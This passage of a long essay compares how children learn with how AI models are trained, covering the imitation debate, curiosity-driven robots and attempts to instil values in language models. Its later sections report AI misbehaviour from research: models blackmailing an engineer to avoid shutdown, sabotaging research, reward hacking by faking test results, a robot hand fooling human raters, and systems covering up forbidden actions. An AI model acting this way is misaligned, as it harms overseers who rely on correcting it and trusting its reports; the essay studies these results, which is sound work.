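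### Engineers' reasons for the order

These researchers base their arguments on test scores, computing costs and the mathematics of the two losses, not on how children learn. DeepSeek left out supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples would limit exploration, then put some back when the model's output was hard to read. Limozin and colleagues defend the usual order, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, because it scored higher.

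Dupoux and colleagues do base their argument on how children learn, but they criticise the usual order of training. They also object that a model, unlike a child, almost entirely stops learning once it is in use.

This sequence therefore seems to resemble the staged account mostly by coincidence. Engineers put examples before reward because nearly all of a model's early attempts fail, and a score alone doesn't show why. A baby rarely has this problem. When a ribbon connects her ankle to a toy, the toy moves as soon as she kicks, and when she falls over, she can feel which way she fell.

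## The dispute over whether children imitate, and learners that choose their own signal

Richard Sutton thinks nearly all learning is like a baby finding out that her kicks move a toy. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he also thinks large language models are a dead end. When Patel suggested in the interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that children initially learn from imitation, Sutton answered "No, of course not" and asked about the first six months of life.

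Sutton says that infants wave their hands, move their eyes and find out what happens. They may want to make a sound they have heard, but nobody shows them the movements that produce it. He says that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. He considers school an exception that comes later, and says that squirrels learn about the world without it.

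Patel replied by citing the work of Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how culture evolves. To live on seals in the Arctic, people have to make bait, find the animal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison them. Nobody could reason all this out alone, so young hunters copy their elders, perhaps with small changes, and knowledge builds up over generations. Sutton agreed with this account, but called such copying a small thing on top of learning from trial and error and from prediction.

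### Whether Sutton is right about children

Sutton is mostly right about the first six months. Newborns adjust their sucking to hear a sound they like, three-month-olds learn what their kicks do, and there is little reliable evidence of imitation at that age. Dupoux and colleagues add that babies' first vocal play doesn't resemble the speech around them, and that babies with hearing loss also produce it. Patel's example, a baby shaping its mouth like its mother's, is the kind of early imitation psychologists still dispute.

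Sutton's claim that there is no basic process of imitation is harder to judge because it could mean two things. If he means that animals don't copy, he is wrong. Chimpanzees copied useless pokes when they couldn't see inside the box, and most of the school-age children whom Marsh and colleagues tested copied at least one pointless action. Sutton allowed that people might imitate in "extreme cases", but opening a plastic box is an ordinary task. If he means that imitation is built from simpler processes, as it would be if babies learn to imitate by being imitated, the claim is plausible. But imitation could still account for much of what a child learns.

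Whether culture is a small addition depends on what you want to explain. Patel wants to know how people reached the moon, while Sutton is more interested in what people share with squirrels. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), one of the hosts said that human brains had probably changed little in 10,000 years, and Sutton agreed that we are "fundamentally the same machine". If so, nearly everything people can do now that they couldn't do then comes from what they have learned from one another. Culture may therefore have greatly increased what people can achieve without changing much about how they learn.

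Henrich's argument also suggests why overimitation might be useful. A girl who skips every step whose purpose she can't see will do well with a puzzle box, but she may poison herself if she prepares seal meat the same way.

### Muscles and tokens

By 2026, Sutton had narrowed his claim. He told Sequoia Capital that learning from others is "extremely important", but that no animal learns by supervised learning, in which the learner receives the correct output for each input. He argued that our outputs are muscle movements, and nobody gives us examples of those. A child who hears that the capital of France is Paris still has to work out how to say "Paris". Khurram Javed, who founded a company with Sutton, added that if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out.

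Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, defends language models against much of Sutton's criticism but agrees with him on this point. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) says the closest thing to supervised learning in childhood is an adult holding a child's hand around a spoon, and even then the child's brain may not treat the movement as an example to copy.

Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about the word "imitation". Patel meant copying people, which children clearly do. Sutton meant something close to behavioural cloning, which needs a record of the demonstrator's actions in a form the learner can use. Children don't have such a record, but a language model does, because its actions are tokens and so is the text it learns from. The argument about muscles explains why babies can't learn by cloning, but it isn't a reason to avoid cloning where such a record exists.

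In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argues that imitation and RL are not really different kinds of learning. He describes next-token prediction as RL with episodes one token long, in which the model guesses a token and is rewarded for predicting well. The two are closely related, since a cloning update equals an RL update with an unusual reward. But seeing the right token is still very different from finding out only whether a guess was correct. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.001, a learner that has to guess will need about 1,000 attempts to hit on it, whereas cloning learns from the first example.

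A child learning to say "Paris" is somewhere between the two. Nobody tells her which movements to make, but she can compare her attempt with the word she heard, and she learns more from that than she would from a "no".

### Whether the conclusion about AI depends on children

Sutton objects that language models have no goal in the world, that in ordinary use they get no signal about which response was right, and that they stop learning once people start using them. He also expects them to become another example of the pattern he described in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", where he argued that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that can use more computing power. Language models use enormous computing power, but they also depend on a limited supply of human text.

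None of these objections depends on how babies learn. The supply of text would be limited even if babies imitated from their first day, and text might still be the best starting point for a machine if they never imitated. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he takes inspiration from animals but doesn't treat them as a constraint.

His case therefore depends on how machines behave. He accepts that a program could in principle start from human knowledge and then learn from experience, but says that in practice this has always turned out badly. He speculates that researchers become too attached to the human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero's victories fit his claim about practice fairly well, although it differed from earlier versions in other ways. AlphaStar doesn't fit, since without human games its agents lost to the easiest built-in opponent.

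Patel borrows AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel. Fossil fuel is finite, but nobody could have gone from water wheels to solar panels without it. Patel notes that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad through RL, and that nobody knew how to get there by RL from scratch. Sutton had already replied that mathematics is a special case, because a program can work out the consequences of its steps without learning how the physical world behaves.

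The fossil fuel comparison is a good argument for starting with text. It is weaker evidence that a model can later stop relying on text, which is what Sutton doubts. Patel expects language models to reach human-level AI first and then build successors of the kind Sutton wants.

The disagreement had narrowed by 2026. Javed told Sequoia Capital that he had no objection to any amount of pretraining, and that the real problem was that the models stop learning afterwards. The comparison with children is most useful on this point, because a child's brain does not stop changing at a set date.

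### Learning from observation and from action

Dupoux and colleagues rely on child development much more than Sutton does. They divide learning into System A, which learns from observation, and System B, which learns from action. One of their examples of System A is how infants learn to tell faces apart. Six-month-olds can distinguish individual monkeys' faces as well as they can human faces. By nine months, they have specialised in human faces without needing a reward, and have largely lost this ability with monkeys.

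A learner with only System A can't choose what it sees, and it has trouble telling causes from coincidences. System B can test causes and find new solutions, but usually needs a great many attempts and a clear reward. Sutton's proposed agent also has both parts, since it learns from reward and learns a model of the world from everything it senses.

System A can help System B learn in several ways. It can summarise what the learner sees, so that there is less to explore. The agent CURL learned a compact description of Atari screens and then played as well as an agent given a description written by engineers. System A can also predict what an action would do. If a robot needs the right sequence of four actions and has five options at each step, there are 625 possible sequences, and the robot can check them all without moving if its model is accurate. Finally, System A's prediction errors can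 serve as a reward for exploring, since a surprise often means there is something to learn.

This help matters because rewards contain so little information. Patel estimates that a model trained on right-or-wrong results learns about one bit from each attempt, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long. One bit is the maximum, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time averages about 0.08 bits per attempt.

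System B helps in return by giving System A better things to observe. A baby who picks up a cup can turn it over and look at the bottom. A baby who crawls across the room to get a ball also sees the room from the other side, even though she wasn't trying to. Acting also helps separate causes from coincidences. A girl might notice that the light comes on whenever her father stands by the door, but she has to press the switch herself to find out what turns it on.

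### Why imitation needs both

Dupoux and colleagues use imitation to show how closely the two systems have to work together. A boy who watches his mother eat with a spoon has to map her movements onto his own, much shorter arm. This is the correspondence problem, which roboticists call retargeting.

On their account, the boy first learns from his own play what his movements do. System B produces the movements, and System A learns to predict their effects. He also uses System A to work out what his mother is doing when he watches her. He then looks for a movement of his own that either has the same result or corresponds to hers, tries it, and watches her again if it fails. Robots mostly avoid this problem because a person operates the robot's arm directly while the computer records the commands. But this limits how many skills engineers can teach, since somebody has to operate the robot for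 each one.

If this analysis is right, imitation depends on trial and error and so can't come before it. Sutton could then be right that imitation isn't a basic process and still be wrong to treat it as unimportant. But Dupoux and colleagues leave out a possible shortcut. Parents who copy their babies may solve part of the correspondence problem for them.

### System M

The third part of the proposal, System M, controls when the other two are used. It would monitor uncertainty, prediction error and signals such as pain or another person's direct gaze, and use them to open and close connections between System A, System B and memory. During sleep, for example, the brain largely shuts off movement and incoming sensations, while memory and both learning systems stay active. Crows and macaques also switch between watching others and solving a problem themselves, depending on how new the problem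 is and how well they are doing.

Dupoux and colleagues propose that the rules of System M should be fixed from the start, as though evolution had set them, while Systems A and B keep learning. They argue that fixed rules are compatible with school teaching people new ways to learn. For example, the rules could make a learner always pay attention when someone points or makes eye contact.

The evidence from newborns supports their claim that both systems work from birth, which is their main reason for objecting to separate training phases. But this doesn't show that a machine would learn better without phases. An engineer can choose the order of training, whereas a baby can't finish learning by listening before she starts learning with her body. In the most careful comparison on mathematics, training on examples and then on reward worked better than the methods that mixed the two.

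System M is a blueprint without experiments, so nobody can yet test it against a fixed sequence. *TFGN* (2026) describes what it calls the first working loop between Systems A and M in a large language model. The network predicts its own next internal state and uses its prediction errors to control how it learns. However, this System A predicts the network's behaviour rather than the outside world, and there is no System B, so the experiment can't show whether a controller would choose well between watching and acting.

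### Robots that choose how to learn

Much simpler learners have been making this choice for over a decade, using an approach called socially guided intrinsic motivation, which combines curiosity with help from teachers. *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018) describes an early version, SGIM-D. A robot arm had to learn to cast a fishing line so that the float landed at any chosen point on the water. Each cast depended on 25 numbers, and because the line was flexible, small changes could have complicated effects.

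Random movements rarely sent the float to some parts of the water. A person could demonstrate a cast that reached one of them, and the robot could then learn to reach nearby points by trying variations. The two signals may therefore make up for each other's weaknesses, since demonstrations show a learner places it might never find, and practice covers the many places that no teacher has the patience to demonstrate. But SGIM-D couldn't request a demonstration and had to wait until the teacher decided to give one.

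In *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (2018), Nguyen and Oudeyer gave that decision to the learner. Their program, SGIM-ACTS, controlled a simulated arm that could throw a ball to a given distance and height or place it at a given angle. In each episode, the program chose a target and whether to practise alone, copy a teacher's movement, or try to reach a teacher's result in its own way. When it used a teacher, it also chose which one.

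Nguyen later gave the general rule for such choices as

$$\text{im}(\sigma,\omega) = \kappa(\sigma)\cdot \text{progress}(\sigma,\omega)$$

where $\sigma$ is a way of learning, $\omega$ is a target, and progress is how much the robot has recently improved at that target by learning in that way. Nguyen calls $\kappa$ the cost of the strategy, but since it multiplies progress, it has to be smaller when help is more expensive. The robot favours the combination with the highest value.

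For example, suppose practising alone has recently reduced the arm's average miss by 4 centimetres, and copying a teacher has reduced it by 10. If $\kappa$ is 1 for practice and 0.5 for the teacher, the values are 4 and 5, so the robot asks for help. Once copying reduces the miss by only 6 centimetres, its value falls to 3, and the robot goes back to practising.

A robot that follows this rule will tend to avoid both targets it has mastered and targets it can't reach, because it makes no progress on either. Other robots ask for help when they are uncertain, which is closer to what the toddlers did when they followed their mothers' advice only on steps near the limit of their ability. But uncertainty can be misleading. A robot trying to predict a coin toss will always be uncertain but never make progress, so under the rule above it would stop trying.

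SGIM-ACTS learned significantly more efficiently than programs that used only one of these strategies. It also chose suitable strategies for different targets and made good use of teachers with different levels of skill. This is some of the most direct evidence that a learner can benefit from combining signals. However, a comparison with single-strategy programs can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing well and how much from having several signals. That would require a comparison with a program that chose among the same strategies at random.

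The researchers also provided the list of strategies, the teachers and the measure of success. Progress is hard to measure when there are many possible movements, because the robot needs several attempts at similar targets to detect improvement. Learning everything a child might learn in this way would be much harder than learning to control one arm.

Babies seem to be similarly selective. Nguyen cites studies in which infants preferred to learn from reliable people and paid more attention to adults who were likely to tell them something new. If children choose signals partly by how much progress they make with them, they may not use the signals in any single order. A girl might teach herself to climb in the same month that she learns to tie her shoelaces by copying.

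### What evolution supplies

A robot arm like this starts with almost no skills, but animals don't. Karpathy points out that a zebra can run after its mother within an hour or so of birth. It couldn't do this if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained RL policy would. He argues that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing, and that most of the rest is fine-tuning of abilities that evolution built in. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because engineers can't rerun evolution but do have a lot of text to train on.

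The zebra is a good argument against treating a squirrel as proof that a blank network could learn everything from experience. It is weaker evidence about people, because human babies need about a year to start walking, and practice predicts their skill better than age does. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025), Karpathy went further and suggested that people hardly use RL for thinking, only for things like throwing a ball. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* because assuming that people do use RL for thinking helps him predict their behavior, but neither he nor Karpathy offers experimental evidence.

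Patel objected that evolution passes on very little knowledge. He put human DNA at about three gigabytes, though its roughly three billion letters fit in less than one gigabyte at two bits each. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. DNA can't specify every connection in a brain, so Patel thinks evolution mainly supplies a method of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge.

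Karpathy partly agreed, but said that pretraining gives a model both facts and general abilities, such as learning from examples in its prompt. He suspects that the facts may get in the way, and would like to find out how to remove some of them while keeping the abilities. The comparison with evolution would be more reasonable for such a model, but nobody has built one.

Evolution also gives babies things that pretraining doesn't give a model. Dupoux and colleagues describe built-in preferences, such as newborns' interest in faces, which may be little more than a preference for a dark T shape on a light background. This takes little DNA to specify, but it makes a baby spend hours looking at the people who can teach her. Her eyesight and control over her limbs also improve gradually on an inherited timetable, and she finds some things pleasant or painful from the start. A pretrained model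 has no such motives, so engineers have to add a reward afterwards.

Pretraining also supplies some of what children get from culture. A child is born without a language and learns one from the people around her, while a language model has learned from a large body of text before it takes its first action. Patel points out that engineers reverse the human order. They start with an imitator and hope that RL will give it goals, whereas evolution produced a creature that pursues goals and can choose to imitate.

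Dupoux and colleagues propose imitating evolution more directly. A set of numbers $\phi$, analogous to DNA, determines how Systems A and B start out and how System M controls them. The agent then lives a simulated life, in which A and B learn but M stays fixed. At the end, the program scores that life and adjusts $\phi$ for the next generation. This is slow because each life provides only one score. A million lives of one hour each would take 114 years on a single computer, and they expect the search to need millions.

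Another option is to write the starting abilities by hand. In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2024) favour AI systems that begin with some innate skills and learn the rest from the world and other people. But they acknowledge that systems built this way had not yet surpassed children younger than toddlers.

Sutton told Patel that every child has to learn about the world again, but engineers could let one machine learn and then copy it, so that later machines start with everything it has learned. He expects this to save much more effort than learning from people, but the first machine would still need a starting point.

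## Teaching a model values by example, explanation and reward

People have often suggested bringing up an AI like a child, since a child with kind parents usually becomes a fairly kind adult. Parents set an example, praise and punish, and explain why some things are wrong. Supporters of this idea hope that similar treatment would give a machine good values. If engineers then copied that machine, every copy would start with whatever values they gave the first.

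### A lever without its machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) that this would not work. The title comes from a story about a spaceship captain who captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He pries off the lever that makes it do this and takes it back to his own ship. Yudkowsky thinks good parenting is like that lever. It works on children because natural selection has given them machinery that responds to it, and we overlook the machinery because every child has it.

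He compares this with an animal that grows thick fur in cold weather. This animal needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it also has to detect the cold. Similarly, a child who returns kindness for kindness needs more machinery than one who would be kind however people treated her. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of languages without a consistent grammar end up speaking a language that has one, so they don't simply absorb what is around them. A program designed only to make as many paperclips as possible would still do that even if it were raised kindly.

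Yudkowsky concludes that programming a machine to be kind in all circumstances would be easier than programming one that becomes kind if it has good parents. This is a strong argument against expecting a machine to respond to kindness just because children do. But it doesn't establish how complicated the machinery behind that response is, or whether engineers would have to write it themselves.

He also asked whether programmers would really write code to make an AI plot rebellion when it was deprived of something. By 2025, language models in tests had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down, although nobody had written code for that. They had probably learned this behavior from text, which includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers. A language model may therefore learn from text some of the responses that children inherit, including ones that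 engineers don't want.

### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022 that people learn most of their values during their own lives. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such experiences, the person has a "shard", an influence on decisions that favours friendship in similar situations. On this theory, a person's values are a collection of shards that different situations activate.

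Turner and Pope base part of their argument on what genes can specify. To fear death, a person needs a concept of death, which each brain learns for itself and stores in its own way. Genes can't wire fear to that concept if they can't determine where the brain will store it. They can specify simpler things, such as a liking for sugar and a general method of learning, so Turner and Pope think experience has to supply most of the rest. If they are right, what genes specify might be simple enough for engineers to provide in an AI. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes shard theory as focusing on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

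One objection to shard theory is that twin studies find even political attitudes to be partly heritable. This is compatible with the theory, because genes that don't contain any political ideas could still influence attitudes by affecting temperament or the way people learn. But then small differences between learners can lead to different values even when their experiences are similar, and a language model differs from a child much more than two siblings differ from each other.

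*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compared shard theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences that could make values less dependent on context. For example, a girl who decides that lying is wrong might be honest in a situation where nobody has ever rewarded her for honesty. This omission matters here because explaining a reason to a child is an attempt at this kind of top-down influence.

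Even in the example of the smiling friend, something has to make smiles rewarding. People evolved to find them rewarding, but engineers have to choose a machine's rewards, and they can choose badly. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using ratings from people who watched it through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Children also learn to fool their parents, but parents usually know more and often find out. Engineers may not have this advantage over a very capable machine.

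### Explaining reasons to children

Psychologists use the term "induction" for discipline that explains how a child's behaviour affects other people. For example, a father might tell his son "She's crying because you took her bear" instead of threatening to take away his toys. In 1967, Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared the discipline that seventh-graders received with several measures of their moral development, such as how guilty they felt about wrongdoing. Children tended to score higher if their mothers often used induction and lower if their mothers relied on force and threats. This pattern appeared mainly in middle-class families.

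Later studies have often found similar correlations, but these have the same weaknesses as the evidence that babies learn to imitate by being imitated. Patient parents may pass on genes for patience, and children who listen are easier to reason with. Randomised trials of parenting courses avoid both problems, but the courses usually change several things at once, including how parents praise and punish.

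Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of giving children a reason for a rule. In 1969, Ross Parke reported an experiment in which boys heard an unpleasant noise when they reached for certain toys. Boys who had also heard a reason to leave the toys alone, such as that the toys might break, touched them less after the adult left. This is good evidence that a reason can make a prohibition more effective for a few minutes, but much weaker evidence that years of explanations give a child better values.

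### What Anthropic trained Claude on

Researchers can randomise a language model's training much more easily than a child's upbringing. Anthropic had found that its Claude models, like those of other companies, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads in emails that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training the models not to behave badly in such dilemmas.

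They think the main cause was a gap in the earlier safety training. It was mostly conversations, while in the dilemmas the model sent emails and used other tools on its own. Because this was unfamiliar, the model seems to have fallen back on pretraining and continued the story as a fictional AI might. One piece of evidence is that it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

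The obvious remedy was to train the model on examples of good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar dilemmas and kept only the responses in which the model behaved well. They generated a second set of responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be honest and to think carefully about the role of AI, and removed those instructions before training. The model behaved well in both sets, but the responses in the second set discussed the ethics of the situation more.

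A third set looked quite different. In it, a person faced the dilemma and asked for advice. For example, an engineer at a power company asked whether automatic defences against hackers should have more freedom to act without human approval. The researchers measured how often each version of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

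| Additional training | Size of training set (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples of good behaviour work better if they include good reasons. The difference between 15% and 3% supports this, and the number of examples doesn't explain it, because the results were similar when each set had 8,000. However, the best set of added instructions also told the model to follow established rules and leave final decisions to people, so the resulting responses may have expressed different values as well as explained their values more fully.

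The advice results also suggest that reasons are not enough on their own. Claude drafted each answer with instructions to follow its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. It then compared the draft with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as with no additional training. The drafts presumably contained advice and reasons too, so the quality of the reasons seems to matter a lot.

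### Why practising for the test did not carry over

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the model's test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit covering many other situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in that audit, although its training set was about a tenth the size of the smaller set of dilemmas. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Those two models also differed in other ways, so the audit of the experimental models is better evidence.

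Kutasov and colleagues describe this as fixing a symptom without fixing the underlying problem. They don't show exactly what the model learned, but it may have learned to recognise the set-up, which has a distinctive combination of an AI with a strong goal, a threat to that goal and a useful secret in somebody's email. A model that refuses whenever this combination appears will pass the test but learn little about other temptations, much as the Sokoban model matched its training examples while ignoring the instruction in its prompt. Recognising the set-up wouldn't help a model trained on advice, because its training conversations share little with the test except the ethical principles.

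Training a model for the test also makes the test less useful. If the model still has the problem but no longer shows it on the test, engineers may wrongly believe they have solved it.

### Documents, stories and rewards

In another approach, the researchers had Claude write documents about its constitution in the style of ordinary web pages, along with stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a model on this text before teaching it to hold conversations. With enough of this text, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

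Models that knew the constitution's contents better also tended to behave better, so the training seems to have taught them more than how to recite it. But the models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A child might similarly know what her parents believe without believing it herself.

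These benefits lasted through a later round of RL, and the models kept improving. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues made the RL tasks more varied by describing tools that the model could use but didn't need, which made its behaviour in the dilemmas improve slightly faster. They report that the gains from documents, examples and rewards add up. This is some of the better evidence that combining learning signals helps with values as well as skills.

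It is less clear how far the improvement extends. Writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) said that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on its new models for about a year. Lindsey also mentioned recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

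The two accounts are compatible, because one kind of training can generalise much better than another and still leave many situations uncovered. The experiments tested older models for a few known kinds of misbehaviour, while Lindsey was writing about newer models that work on harder tasks with less supervision. A score near zero on the dilemmas does not show that the model has good values in general.

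### When the framing changes the lesson

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack, or earn reward without doing what the engineers wanted. A model might, for example, write a program that recognises the tests it has to pass and prints the expected answers. Training that encourages this makes the model a worse programmer and might also make it behave badly in other ways.

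Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can happen when a model learns from bad examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave people. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

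Engineers deliberately use this in a technique called inoculation prompting. During training, they prompt the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling it to write code that works only on the tests. They leave the request out when they use the model, and it then misbehaves less than if they had trained it without the request. According to Anthropic's account of its 2025 experiments, other researchers found that the technique can prevent the kind of spread Betley observed, and that using it during RL can reduce reward hacking. But it is hard to predict which request will work best, and longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

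The mathematics of behavioural cloning offers a partial explanation. Before a network turns its scores for the possible actions into probabilities, each action $a$ has a raw score, $z_a$. Training on an example in which the demonstrator took action $a$ pushes that score up in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_a}\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 1-\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

If the prompt doesn't ask for cheating and the model gives cheating a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If the prompt asks for cheating and this raises the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. Training changes the model less in the second case because the request already makes cheating likely.

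By the same reasoning, a model should learn more from examples of good behaviour when the prompt encourages bad behaviour. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues report that the model's rate of misbehaviour fell further when they told it to be ruthless and then trained it on well-behaved responses.

Children can also learn different things from the same behaviour. In 1965, Jonathan Freedman told boys not to play with an attractive toy robot, threatening some severely and others mildly. Almost all of them obeyed. Several weeks later, another adult let them play with whatever they liked. Most of the boys who had received the severe threat played with the robot, but only about a third of the others did. The usual interpretation is that a boy who resists a toy without much pressure concludes that he doesn't really want it or that playing with it is wrong, while a severe threat gives him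 another explanation for his behaviour. The result resembles that of the experiment in which children who expected a certificate for drawing lost interest in drawing.

### Whether child-rearing explains these results

Inoculation prompting can be explained without the comparison with Freedman's boys, because how hard training pushes the model predicts the effect in both directions, without assuming that a model draws conclusions about itself. But this doesn't explain why bad behaviour spreads from code to other subjects. A theory that Anthropic calls the persona selection model seems more useful there. On this theory, a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, and later training mostly selects one of them. Someone who secretly writes dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways, while someone who writes it for a class probably isn't.

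This could also explain why stories about good AIs help and why the model behaved worse under another name. It has no close parallel in childhood, because a child doesn't start out able to play the part of thousands of different adults and then settle on one.

Training Claude on reasons is also less like explaining reasons to a child than it seems. A parent gives a child reasons, but in the advice experiment the model practised giving reasons to someone else, which is more like having a girl teach her younger brother why he shouldn't hit people. Training on the documents about the constitution is more like receiving an explanation, but Claude wrote those documents as well.

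At least one useful experiment did come from knowledge of people. Because language models learn about characters mostly from text about people, Kutasov and colleagues wrote roughly 12,000 stories in which an AI showed good "mental health", for instance by setting boundaries or handling self-criticism well. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. But the researchers say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked just as well, so the improvement may not depend on the psychology.

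A simpler reason why explanations help both children and models may be that they show the learner which other situations a lesson applies to. "Don't pull the cat's tail" covers one action, while "it hurts her" also covers kicking her and pulling the dog's tail. This only works if the learner understands the explanation and already gives some weight to whether the cat gets hurt. Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because children may inherit much of their concern for others, while a language model has to get something that works like it from text and later training.

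Researchers could test whether models learn from the reasons given in their training examples. They could train one model on responses that refuse blackmail because it harms people, and another on responses that refuse because the blackmailer would be caught. Both training sets would contain the same behaviour and equally long explanations. If the reasons matter, the second model should blackmail more often than the first when nobody could find out.
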